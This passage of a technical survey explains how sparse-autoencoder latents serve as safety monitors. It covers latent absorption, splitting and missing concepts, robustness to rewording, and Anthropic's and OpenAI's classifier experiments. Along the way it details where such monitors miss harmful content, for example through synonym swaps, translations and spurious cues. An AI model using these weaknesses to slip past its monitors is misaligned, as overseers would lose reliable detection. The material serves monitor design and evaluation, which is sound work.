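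Misses caused by the threshold are easier to repair, because the latent's value before σ is low but still higher than on unrelated text. A developer can check for this by comparing the values before σ on missed and unrelated texts. If the missed texts score clearly higher, the threshold caused the misses. Otherwise, absorption or a missing concept is more likely.

### How often latents miss words

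To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues found the main latent or latents for a letter, then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of them. For each of these words, they estimated the effect of removing each active latent. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the second-largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the fraction of all words the probe classified correctly that were absorbed.

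The absorption rate is lower than the share of words a monitor would miss. In a hypothetical example, the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S. The main latent does not activate on 150 of them, and a single other latent clearly takes over on 60 of those. The absorption rate is 6%, but a monitor using the main latent would miss 15% of the words.

*A is for Absorption* describes its measure as conservative because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the concept together or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then copied the letter to the position where it answers. Instead of removing latents, *SAEBench* calculates how much of the probe's direction each one contributes. This works at every layer and can count partial and shared absorption.

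Absorption was higher in sparser SAEs and in wider ones. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak repeated the first-letter measurement on 16,000-latent SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and got an average rate of 3.2%. The rate was 12.7% with 22 active latents per token and 1.0% with 445. These rates were about a third of those in *SAEBench* but changed with sparsity in the same way. In the original experiment, rates also differed widely between letters, so the rate for a particular letter can be much higher than an average of 3%.

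It is less clear how far these rates apply to other concepts. kubadvorak got similar rates for last letters but not for capitalisation. By the *SAEBench* method, another latent had taken over on 12% of 130 candidate tokens, against 3% for a randomly chosen direction. By the original method, which checks what the model uses, this happened on none of 727 tokens, and on none of 273 in the larger Gemma 2 9B. This may be because the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents, so no single one can replace the main one. Capitalisation was the only such property with enough tokens to test properly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

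In at least one clear case, a latent missed part of a concept defined by meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model that writes children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent fired on that name instead.

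For a monitor, the number of missed cases matters more than the two measures of absorption. If a latent does not activate on a text that contains the concept, the developer has a miss to correct, regardless of which latent carries the model's knowledge of it.

### Concepts split across latents

Sometimes a concept divides more neatly, with each latent detecting a describable part of it, which is called splitting. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lower-case L and another for words that start with a capital L. A monitor that raises an alarm when either latent fires covers both.

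When a concept is split across several latents, a developer may stop after finding the first. The team's test for splitting can catch this. They trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, which hadn't split, no extra latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01.

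Absorbed cases show up less clearly in this test because each absorbing latent may cover only one word. For example, adding latent 1085 to a monitor for S lets it detect "short", but not the next word it misses.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested probes on 113 datasets covering a wide range of concepts. Probes on the single best latent of a 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE had an average accuracy of 76.3%, and using five latents raised it only to 80.0%. The gain is real, since repeating the test with new random seeds moved these averages by only about 0.2 points.

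To find the latents that a monitor lacks, a developer can reuse the procedure from the first-letter experiment. The developer runs an activation probe and the monitor on the same labelled texts and lists the true cases that only the probe catches. Latents that are repeatedly active in those cases are candidates to add. The developer then needs to test the enlarged monitor on new texts, because most added latents could cause false alarms. A latent for the word "short" is an exception in a monitor for words that start with S, since every word it detects starts with S.

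Bussmann and colleagues instead changed how the SAE trains. Their Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups, and each group, from the smallest to the full set, has to rebuild the activation by itself. In the example with "short", suppose the smallest group contains only latent 1. If latent 1 fires, the group rebuilds (1, 0) and the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the group rebuilds (0, 0) and the squared error is 2. Failing to fire on "short" now increases the error because latent 2 isn't in the group to compensate.

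*SAEBench* compared several SAE designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. They reduce absorption but don't eliminate it, and they help only developers who can train a Matryoshka SAE or find a public one.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

The worst case for a monitor is a concept with no latent at all, as with some London boroughs in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. A larger SAE can fill some of these gaps, but much of its extra capacity does not go to new concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that smaller SAEs were incomplete by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. Bussmann and colleagues report that only about a third of the latents in an SAE twice the size stood for new concepts. The rest stood for concepts similar to those in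 the smaller SAE, in a sparser form.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, it mixes concepts that tend to occur together into the same latent. A monitor on such a latent might respond to the wrong concept. Developers therefore seem to have to choose between a small SAE whose latents mix concepts and a large one whose latents miss part of their concept.

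A developer can check whether the latents are missing a concept by training two probes on the same labelled texts, one on the latents and one on the model's activations. If only the activation probe detects the concept, the SAE has probably lost it, perhaps in its reconstruction error, and choosing different latents won't recover it.

### Larger dictionaries that recover both levels

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs need not have either blurred latents or latents with gaps. In their theory, a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic concepts, called atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs recover more atoms as they get larger, starting with the most common. An SAE is sure to recover an atom that occurs often enough compared with all the atoms too rare to fit in the SAE, taken together. This agrees with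 the earlier finding that rare concepts tend to lack latents.

The theory predicts that giving an SAE more latents can make a general latent disappear, and that adding still more can bring it back. With room for one latent, an SAE learns a general one, say for pets. With room for two, it learns one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn separate latents for pet, dog and cat.

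Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts. In the Gemini SAEs, the latent that best detected words starting with A caught these shares of four groups of words:

| Number of latents | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
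| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" each caught 78% to 89% of their words, while the general latent missed most of them. The SAE with 131,072 latents captured both the general and the specific level. On average across three hierarchies of concepts (word beginnings, places and species), the two largest SAE sizes gave the best results at every level.

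This seems to contradict the first-letter experiment, in which wider SAEs had more absorption, and Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity was lower with a million latents than with 65,000. Sparsity may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues let 32 latents fire in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their largest. When they let 128 fire in the smaller SAEs too, the dip in the table disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, which fits the much higher absorption rates in sparse Gemma SAEs. If so, widening an SAE without letting more latents fire could easily make the gaps worse.

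The result is encouraging, but it doesn't yet justify trusting a large SAE in a monitor. Monitors usually read a language model's residual stream token by token, and Peng and colleagues name that setting as the next one to test. Even their largest SAE missed 2% to 7% of the words in three of the groups. When a layer has several public SAEs, a developer can compare their recall on the same labelled texts, including less sparse SAEs that someone comparing only labels might overlook.

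### Replacing one word with a synonym

A monitor's output should also stay the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that evaluations of SAEs have overlooked how robust latents are to changes in the input. A developer can test robustness to ordinary rewording by making, say, 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and comparing the latents' activations.

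One possible measure is overlap, the share of the k strongest latents for the original text that are also among the k strongest for the variant. If k is 10 and seven latents are among the strongest for both texts, the overlap is 70%.

The developer can also check whether the particular latents that the monitor reads switch on or off.

The overlap can fall even if none of those latents switches, because a small change in strength can move a latent from tenth place to eleventh and so off the list. A latent can also keep firing while many others change.

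For a monitor that uses one or a few latents, switching matters more than overlap. Even if the overlap is 70%, a monitor that checks only whether one of its latents is above zero will give the same answer for every variant, as long as none of those latents switches on or off. A monitor with a higher threshold could change its answer without any latent switching off, for example if the threshold is 1.5 and a latent falls from 2.1 to 0.9. Fifty variants are also too few to rule out rare failures. A latent that switches off in 5% of all possible variants of a text would still have about an 8% chance of staying on in 50 random ones.

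The overlap matters more to a monitor that uses many latents, and how much it matters depends on how the monitor combines them. Suppose the monitor compares each text with a known example and raises an alarm if at least eight of the ten strongest latents match. At an overlap of 70%, only seven would match, so it would miss the reworded text. For a latent probe, which adds up weighted strengths, the same change may barely change the score. If the original text scores 8.0 and the three latents that drop out contributed 0.3 each, the score falls to 7.1 at worst. It falls by less if those latents still fire weakly or the latents that replace them also have positive weights. If the three contributed 2.0 each, the score could fall to 2.0.

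A developer can't tell from overlap alone which of these will happen. A better test is to score the variants with the finished monitor and count the true cases that drop below the threshold. Swapping in a single synonym is also about the smallest possible change of wording, and a full paraphrase or a translation could change the scores more.

### Retraining the SAE or fine-tuning the model

A developer who replaces an SAE with a newly trained one has to find the relevant latents again. Peng and colleagues note that SAEs can learn different features even if they differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Latent 6510 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 6510 in another, and the new SAE may have no close equivalent of the old latent.

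In their own experiments, they tested larger changes and counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE trained on the same texts. With different selections of training texts, the share was lower, between 26% and 59% for SAEs with 16,384 latents. (For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, it was at most 15%.) In both SAE comparisons, latents for common concepts were more likely to have a match than latents for rare ones. A latent used to monitor SQL is therefore more likely to have a match in a new SAE than one for something that seldom appears in the training data.

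A new latent that matches an old one in direction may not fire on the same texts. Peng and colleagues found that about 73% of latents in the Gemini SAEs persisted across sizes when compared by direction, but about 60% did when compared by when they fired.

The random seed can also affect which SAE design scores best. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with three seeds, and scored them on the *SAEBench* tests. On several tests, each seed gave a different winner, so a developer who trained each version only once would have picked a design largely by luck.

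Fine-tuning changes the activations that go into the SAE but not the SAE itself. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs from the base Gemma model work nearly as well on the chat model, but they measured how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions. A latent could miss a tenth of the true cases it used to catch without affecting that measure much, since it is one of thousands and fires on few tokens. After fine-tuning, the developer needs to rerun the monitor on the labelled texts, including their hard negatives and reworded variants, and reset the threshold if the scores have changed.

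## Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts

Deciding whether a prompt seeks help with a biological weapon is harder than deciding whether it contains SQL, because no parser can check the answer and many harmless questions about disease share their vocabulary with harmful ones. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) tested whether latents could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and whether they did so better than raw activations.

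The Anthropic team called the results preliminary and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's early experiments, not a finished paper. The comparison still framed the question for later studies of what the latents add when a developer already has the raw activations. Those studies cover other concepts, such as harassment and violence, and more than a hundred classification tasks.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. Bricken and colleagues wanted a classifier as well because each safeguard might catch some harmful prompts that the other missed.

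### Models, training text and prompts

The team used Claude 3 Sonnet and an 18-layer model from its other interpretability experiments, and read the residual stream at the middle layer of each. The SAE for Sonnet had 1 million latents.

Both SAEs were trained on extra biology text because an SAE can otherwise have few latents for a rare concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, and that the closest ones responded to dangerous or illegal items in general. After the team added synthetic text on the subject to the training data, the SAE learned narrower latents. This is one way to get a latent for a rare concept, but the developer has to know in advance what the monitor will look for and has to train a new SAE.

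The team trained probes on latents and on raw activations using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability that the prompt is harmful. For latents, it added an L1 penalty, which sets most of the weights to zero and leaves fewer latents for a person to read through. For raw activations, it used an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small without removing many. The team trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and chose the strength of each penalty using a held-out synthetic set. It then tested the classifiers on several more synthetic sets and one set of prompts written by people.

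If a language model was trained with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, the texts used to train the SAE and the classifier need those markers too. The extra biology text improved the latent classifier on every test set except the human one. That text was synthetic, so it may have fitted the SAE partly to the style of synthetic prompts.

### Pooling, and the prompts written by people

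The team turned each prompt into a single list of inputs in two ways. The first used only the last token, whose activation can carry information from all the tokens before it. The second max-pooled both raw activations and latents over the whole prompt.

On the synthetic sets, latents with max-pooling did as well as raw activations or slightly better. But on the human set, reading only the last token worked better than max-pooling in the 18-layer model, and raw activations slightly outperformed latents in Sonnet.

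The human-written set is the more relevant test for a monitor, because users don't write like the program that generated the training data. Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why max-pooling did worse on this set. They suggested that pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which gives it more chances to learn patterns that exist only in synthetic text.

The comparison on the synthetic sets is also in some doubt, because max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations. Each latent is supposed to represent something, but most entries of a raw activation don't. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and a probe looks for the direction (1, 1). The probe's output is 1 on each token but 4 on the max-pooled vector (2, 2), which is unlike either token's activation. Pooling did help Anthropic's raw-activation classifier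 on the synthetic sets, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that pooling raw activations worked poorly on their own data. They suggest that a weak baseline of this kind may have made the latents look better by comparison.

Bricken and colleagues described raw activations as a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most, because latents add a lot of complexity. Anthropic's later paper on the same task, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used probes on raw activations and retrained final layers of the model, with no SAE.

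Cunningham and colleagues also changed the metric, because AUROC is not a reliable guide to performance at the very low false positive rates that a monitor for rare prompts needs. They measured recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving equal weight to the ranges 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%. The 2024 comparison relied on AUROC, so a small lead for either method doesn't show which would catch more harmful prompts at a false positive rate that a developer could accept.

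### Translated and encoded prompts

The best result for latents came from a test under distribution shift. The team translated one of the synthetic test sets into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into machine encodings of text. On this version, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated set.

One example is a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier gave it different labels depending on whether the question was written in standard or text-message spelling. The latent classifier labelled it harmless both times.

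A plausible explanation is that some latents respond to a subject in any language, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent did, while a direction learned from English prompts also picks up features of English. Bricken and colleagues concluded only that latent classifiers may generalise better to new formats. They had one translated test set, and biology material made up 90% of the training mix for the SAE behind the 0.96 result.

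Other evidence on this point is mixed. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers on latents carried over to toxic language in other languages without retraining. But Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for the phrase "living room" that never fired on the French translation. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested shifts between datasets, training each classifier on all but one of 17 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts and testing it on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, raw activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838 for latents. On Gemma 3 27B, latents did better, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%. So the advantage Anthropic found on translated prompts seems to depend on the model, the SAE and the type of shift.

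### Classifying from the reconstruction error

In some of the Sonnet tests, classifiers trained on latents did worse than those trained on raw activations. To see whether the missing information was in the reconstruction error, the team subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the true activation and trained a classifier on the difference. It then gave that classifier's predicted probability to the latent classifier as an extra input, which closed the gap with raw activations.

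The team also tried classifying prompts from the reconstruction error alone, which worked about as well as using the latents or the full activations. This is surprising if the error is thought of as what remains after the SAE has extracted everything meaningful.

Bricken and colleagues offered a tentative explanation, which they did not test. The L1 penalty in SAE training makes latents activate too weakly, an effect that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call shrinkage. Suppose a harmful prompt adds 2.0 of some direction to the activation, and the latent for that direction captures only 1.8. The other 0.2 stays in the error. On harmless prompts, both the latent and this part of the error are zero. A classifier trained on the error can use a larger weight to make up for the smaller value, so it will separate the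 two groups as well as the latent does, unless something else in the error obscures the 0.2.

If shrinkage caused all of the SAE's reconstruction error, a monitor that reads only latents would lose no information, because the error would repeat what the latents already carry. But if the error contains concepts for which the SAE has no latent, the monitor misses part of what the model represents.

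The improvement from adding the error to the latents weakly suggests that the latents miss some concepts. If the error came only from shrinkage, the latents would fully determine it, so adding it would provide no new information. Even then, it could improve the classifier, because the L1 penalty limits the classifier to a few latents and the error combines many more.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, provide better evidence, from other models. They found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. If this were just shrinkage, the predicted error would be a scaled-down copy of the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two would be close to 1, but it was about 0.5. They argue that much of the predictable part consists of concepts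 that the SAE hasn't learned, which fits their finding that this part gets smaller as SAEs get larger.

Shrinkage may explain more of Anthropic's result than of Engels and colleagues' result, because Engels and colleagues studied JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which shrink their latents less than SAEs with an L1 penalty do. But Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also found that probes did slightly worse on SAE reconstructions than on the original activations, mainly on unfamiliar data.

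In either case, a developer can't conclude that an activation contains no sign of harm just because the latents are inactive. To check whether a monitor's latents miss something useful, the developer can add the error as an input and see whether detection improves on new texts. The drawback of keeping the error as a permanent input is that a reviewer can see that it contributed to an alarm but has no label for what it contained.

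### A false cue in the training prompts

The team inspected the prompts that activated the most heavily weighted latents in its classifier. One latent had a large negative weight, so its activation made the classifier more likely to rate a prompt as harmless. It fired on instructions about academic formatting, which have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous.

The classifier had learned this correctly from its data. In three of the synthetic sets, the latent fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a large majority of those were harmless. Suppose a set has 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and the latent fires on 120, of which 90 are harmless. A prompt on which it fires then has a 75% chance of being harmless, compared with 50% for the whole set. Any classifier trained on that set would do better by using the latent as a cue. The team confirmed that this cue could mislead both the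 latent classifier and the raw-activation classifier.

When the team set the latent to zero to remove the cue and retrained the classifier, performance fell on the synthetic sets where the cue was common and stayed the same on the human set. The cue was a product of how the prompts had been generated, so using it improved the classifier's scores on test prompts from a similar source. A developer who had only those synthetic sets would have concluded that the latent was useful and put it back.

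Other teams have found similar cues by examining latents. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmless from harmful prompts, which led them to realise that only their harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation distinguished human from AI-written text in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

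An ordinary probe can also reveal such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues traced the same cue by running one over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it scored punctuation highest. But a probe on raw activations produces a single score, so this method tends to reveal the probe's strongest cue, while a latent classifier lists many cues separately. Latents can be useful even if the final monitor doesn't read them. Because the fault is in the data, a developer can find it with a public SAE for one model, correct the prompts and then train an activation probe on another model.

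Fomin measured how common false cues are by refitting the classifier with one dataset left out at a time and dividing each latent's new weight by its original weight. The lowest of these ratios is the latent's retention. If a latent has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.1 when one is missing, its retention is 0.05, and nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counted latents with retention below 0.5 as false cues, and found that they made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted latents on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The share ranged from 14% to 56% as Fomin varied the cut-off.

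Anthropic compared how often a latent fires on harmful and harmless prompts, but that comparison would have missed some of these false cues. Of the 14 on Llama, six fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack.

Fomin also tried deleting all 14 latents, but this changed AUROC on the left-out datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried overlapping information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these latents cause the drop in performance on new datasets. Developers would probably do better to fix the prompts, for example by giving harmful and harmless ones the same mix of formats, than to delete latents one by one.

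### A decision tree on latents

A logistic regression on latents can still be hard to follow, because its score may be a sum of many terms. Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which classify through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test checks whether one input is above a threshold, and the result determines the next test.

The team chose a depth of five, so classifying a prompt takes at most five questions, although the whole tree can contain up to 31. It also drew a simplified tree of depth two, which needs only three latents, one for the first question and one for each possible follow-up. Each latent fired on a different kind of hazardous content. Their thresholds were all close to zero, so each question was effectively whether the latent had fired. A reviewer can check a verdict from this smaller tree in a few seconds by looking up two latents.

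The trees were less accurate than the logistic regressions. Trees on latents did better than trees on raw activations, as one would expect if single latents have a meaning and single activation entries mostly don't. The team recommended trees only where ease of understanding matters more than performance.

A tree also depends more on each latent firing when it should. In a logistic regression, a latent that doesn't fire removes one term from the sum, and the others can still push the score over the threshold. In the small tree, if the first latent fails to fire on its concept, the prompt goes down the wrong branch and never reaches the test that would have followed. Thresholds near zero also cause the tree to detect concepts that are absent, because a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, weak activations fitted their labels worst.

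## OpenAI's monitors for harassment, violence and false answers

Anthropic's comparison covered one subject and relied mostly on synthetic prompts. Six months later, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI ran a broader one in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested latents on four tasks and added a method they call prompted probing. The developer asks the model whether a text contains the concept, then trains a probe on the resulting activations.

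### The tasks and the SAE

The model was a snapshot of GPT-4o as it ran in ChatGPT.

| Task | Texts | Source of the labels | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | OpenAI moderation passages | experts | 149 with harassment, 373 without |
| Violence | the same passages | experts | 222 with violence, 300 without |
| Wrong answers | GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA questions | a language model with the answer key | 2,030 answers, about half of them wrong |
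| Sentiment | film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | the public dataset | 871 positive, 835 negative |

The moderation set has 2,610 passages, which are single messages or conversations in English and other languages. The experts labelled several kinds of restricted content, and Tillman and Mossing chose two kinds with relatively many positive examples.

SimpleQA is a public set of factual questions that OpenAI selected to be hard for GPT-4o. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time. This makes the task easier, because it removes the borderline cases. It also means that the label depends only on the question, so a probe could score well by recognising the kinds of question GPT-4o gets wrong, without using the answer at all. (No question appears in both the training and the test set, so memorising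 questions wouldn't help.)

The SAE had 512,000 latents and used TopK to keep 64 active per token. Tillman and Mossing trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Unlike the training data for Anthropic's SAEs, this data included no extra text about the monitored concepts, which makes this a better test of a general-purpose SAE. After training, they replaced TopK with JumpReLU and set a single threshold for all latents so that an average of 64 still fired per token. With this change, a latent's value doesn't depend on the other latents, so a finished monitor has to compute only the latents it uses.

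### Four ways to monitor a passage

The simplest monitor needs no labelled examples. The developer shows GPT-4o the passage, asks whether it contains harassment, and compares the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

A last-token probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of a passage. Tillman and Mossing took this activation from three quarters of the way through the layers, where probes did best. If GPT-4o has already processed the passage, the probe adds almost no computation.

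To build a prompted probe, the developer adds the yes-or-no question but ignores the model's answer, and trains a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information about the concept from the whole passage into that activation.

The question can go only after the passage, or both before and after it. If part of the question comes first, the model has to process the whole passage again for each concept. Suppose a developer monitors a 1,000-token conversation for 20 concepts, with a 40-token question for each. With the questions only at the end, the model processes the conversation once and then the 20 questions, or 1,800 tokens. Repeating the conversation for each concept takes at least 20,800. Putting the question only at the end worked almost as well, so Tillman and Mossing did that for their main results.

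The latent probe is a regression on max-pooled latents. Fitting it to all 512,000 latents would be inefficient, so Tillman and Mossing kept the 1,000 that best separated the training examples. They ranked the latents by the absolute difference in mean max-pooled value between passages with and without the concept. A latent that averages 0.1 on harassing passages and 0.9 on others therefore scores 0.8, and the probe can use it as evidence against harassment.

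This ranking favours latents that fire strongly in general, but that matters less when a probe keeps so many. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that rescaling the latents first helps only probes with fewer than 32 latents.

### Results by amount of training data

With few labelled examples, the prompted probe was generally the most accurate method and had its largest lead over the plain last-token probe. With many examples, the latent probe did about as well as the prompted one. Latents also beat the last-token probe on harassment, violence and wrong answers.

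Asking GPT-4o directly was a strong baseline, but all three kinds of probe could beat it with enough training data. The probes did far better on SimpleQA, perhaps because a model that has just given a wrong answer will often also rate it as correct. Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make GPT-4o's answers worse.

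Tillman and Mossing always trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Negative examples are usually plentiful, so the results may understate what a developer can do with a few positive examples. When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam using only 1 to 10 spam emails, adding 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of just enough to match the spam, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra ordinary emails no longer raised it.

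Latents gave good results except on sentiment, where the latent probe did worse than both last-token methods when there were few examples. Tillman and Mossing think that GPT-4o has mostly summed up a review's tone by the last token, so that pooling over the other tokens mainly adds noise. Reading the latents at the last token alone did improve the results, and reading them there before the activation function σ was competitive with the plain probe.

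A latent can be silent because the autoencoder sets all but about 64 latents to zero at each token. Tillman and Mossing note that this destroys some information. A linear probe on the values before σ avoids the loss, because it is also a linear probe on the activation. After max-pooling, though, they found no difference between reading the latents before and after σ, probably because each relevant latent has many chances to fire in a passage of several hundred tokens.

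Accuracy depended little on the number of latents. With the most training data, ten latents were competitive for detecting harassment, few enough that a reviewer could read every label and test each latent on new text.

Combining methods helped little. A latent probe on prompted activations was about as good as a latent probe without the prompt. Adding the model's own yes-or-no answer to a prompted probe gave roughly the same accuracy as the better of the two alone. Tillman and Mossing suggest that prompting and pooling are two ways of collecting the same information from across the passage.

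### Why pooling helps latents but not raw activations

Max-pooling was crucial for latents on most tasks, but it made probes on raw activations worse, partly because it mixes entries from different tokens, as in the two-token example for Anthropic's classifier.

Another reason is that the entries of a raw activation are rarely zero, whatever the text is about. Harassment may take up one sentence in a passage of several hundred tokens. If a latent fires only on the insult, its max-pooled value depends only on the insult, while the maximum of a raw entry depends on all the other tokens too. If an entry varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its maximum over 300 independent tokens will be about 2.9 even without an insult. An insult that adds 1.0 to the entry on one token usually leaves this maximum unchanged, because the value on another token is already higher.

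A probe on raw activations can do better with attention pooling, where it learns how much weight to give each token as well as which direction to read. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooled latents beat last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets, but the share fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use attention pooling. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention probe, so their results show that latents can beat a plain last-token probe, but not that they beat the best probe on raw activations.

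### What the added question contributes

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested prompted probing on three open models and 13 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, always scoring the probe on a collection absent from its training data. To find out which part of the question helps, they varied the instruction after the user's message. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

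| Added instruction | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 31% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.89 | 22% |
| Classify the message as A or B | 0.93 | 22% |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | 0.94 | 51% |

Asking for a classification improved AUROC even when the labels were a meaningless A and B. But at a strict threshold, the probe caught more than twice as many malicious prompts with the real labels as with A and B. On Gemma 4 12B, the real labels raised recall by about 7 percentage points over A and B, and on Qwen3.5 9B by almost nothing. David and Fomin warn that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy. Still, Tillman and Mossing reported only AUROC, which could hide such differences between their methods.

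Prompted probing also now takes less compute. Tillman and Mossing reformatted each conversation before adding the question, so the model had to process it a second time. David and Fomin added a 29-token instruction to the unaltered conversation, reused the model's stored intermediate results, and discarded the instruction before the model replied. The gains also carried over to attention probes and other probes that pool over tokens, which they modelled on those in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

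### New languages and conversations

Tillman and Mossing used the moderation passages to test probes under two kinds of distribution shift. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test between single messages and multi-turn conversations. They did this for both harassment and violence, which gave four cases. Latent probes generalised worse than plain last-token probes in two of the cases. Prompted probes matched or beat the plain probes in all four. The methods differed most when the language changed.

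These comparisons match probes by their accuracy on familiar text, not by how much training data they had. In an invented example, a latent probe trained on 200 examples has an AUROC of 0.92 on English and 0.86 on other languages, while a last-token probe trained on the same number has 0.88 and 0.85. With more examples, the last-token probe reaches 0.92 and 0.89. The latent probe therefore generalises worse when the two are matched on English (0.86 against 0.89), but a developer with only 200 examples would still get slightly better results from it in other languages (0.86 against 0.85).

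The samples are also small. If half of the harassment test passages were in other languages, an AUROC of 0.90 on that half would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. Testing both probes on the same passages makes the comparison between them more precise than this margin suggests, but small differences could still be due to chance.

### Why Anthropic's translated prompts favoured latents

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found the opposite on translated and encoded prompts, where latents did better than raw activations, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. Tillman and Mossing describe their result as consistent with Anthropic's, but it agrees only with the Anthropic results on human-written prompts.

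Anthropic's team tested the effect of language by translating an existing set of prompts, so the content stayed the same. OpenAI's moderation set contains passages in several languages, and the non-English passages probably also differ from the English ones in topic, style and kinds of abuse.

The concepts also differ. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, call bioweapons classification a "mostly lexical" task, meaning it depends largely on particular words. Scientific terms are often similar across languages, while insults and threats rely more on idiom. But this can't be the whole explanation, because latents have done well on a concept close to harassment. When Gallifant and colleagues tested toxic language on Gemma 2, latents reached higher F1 scores than last-token activations, though their results varied more. Classifiers trained on English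 still scored 15% to 20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages.

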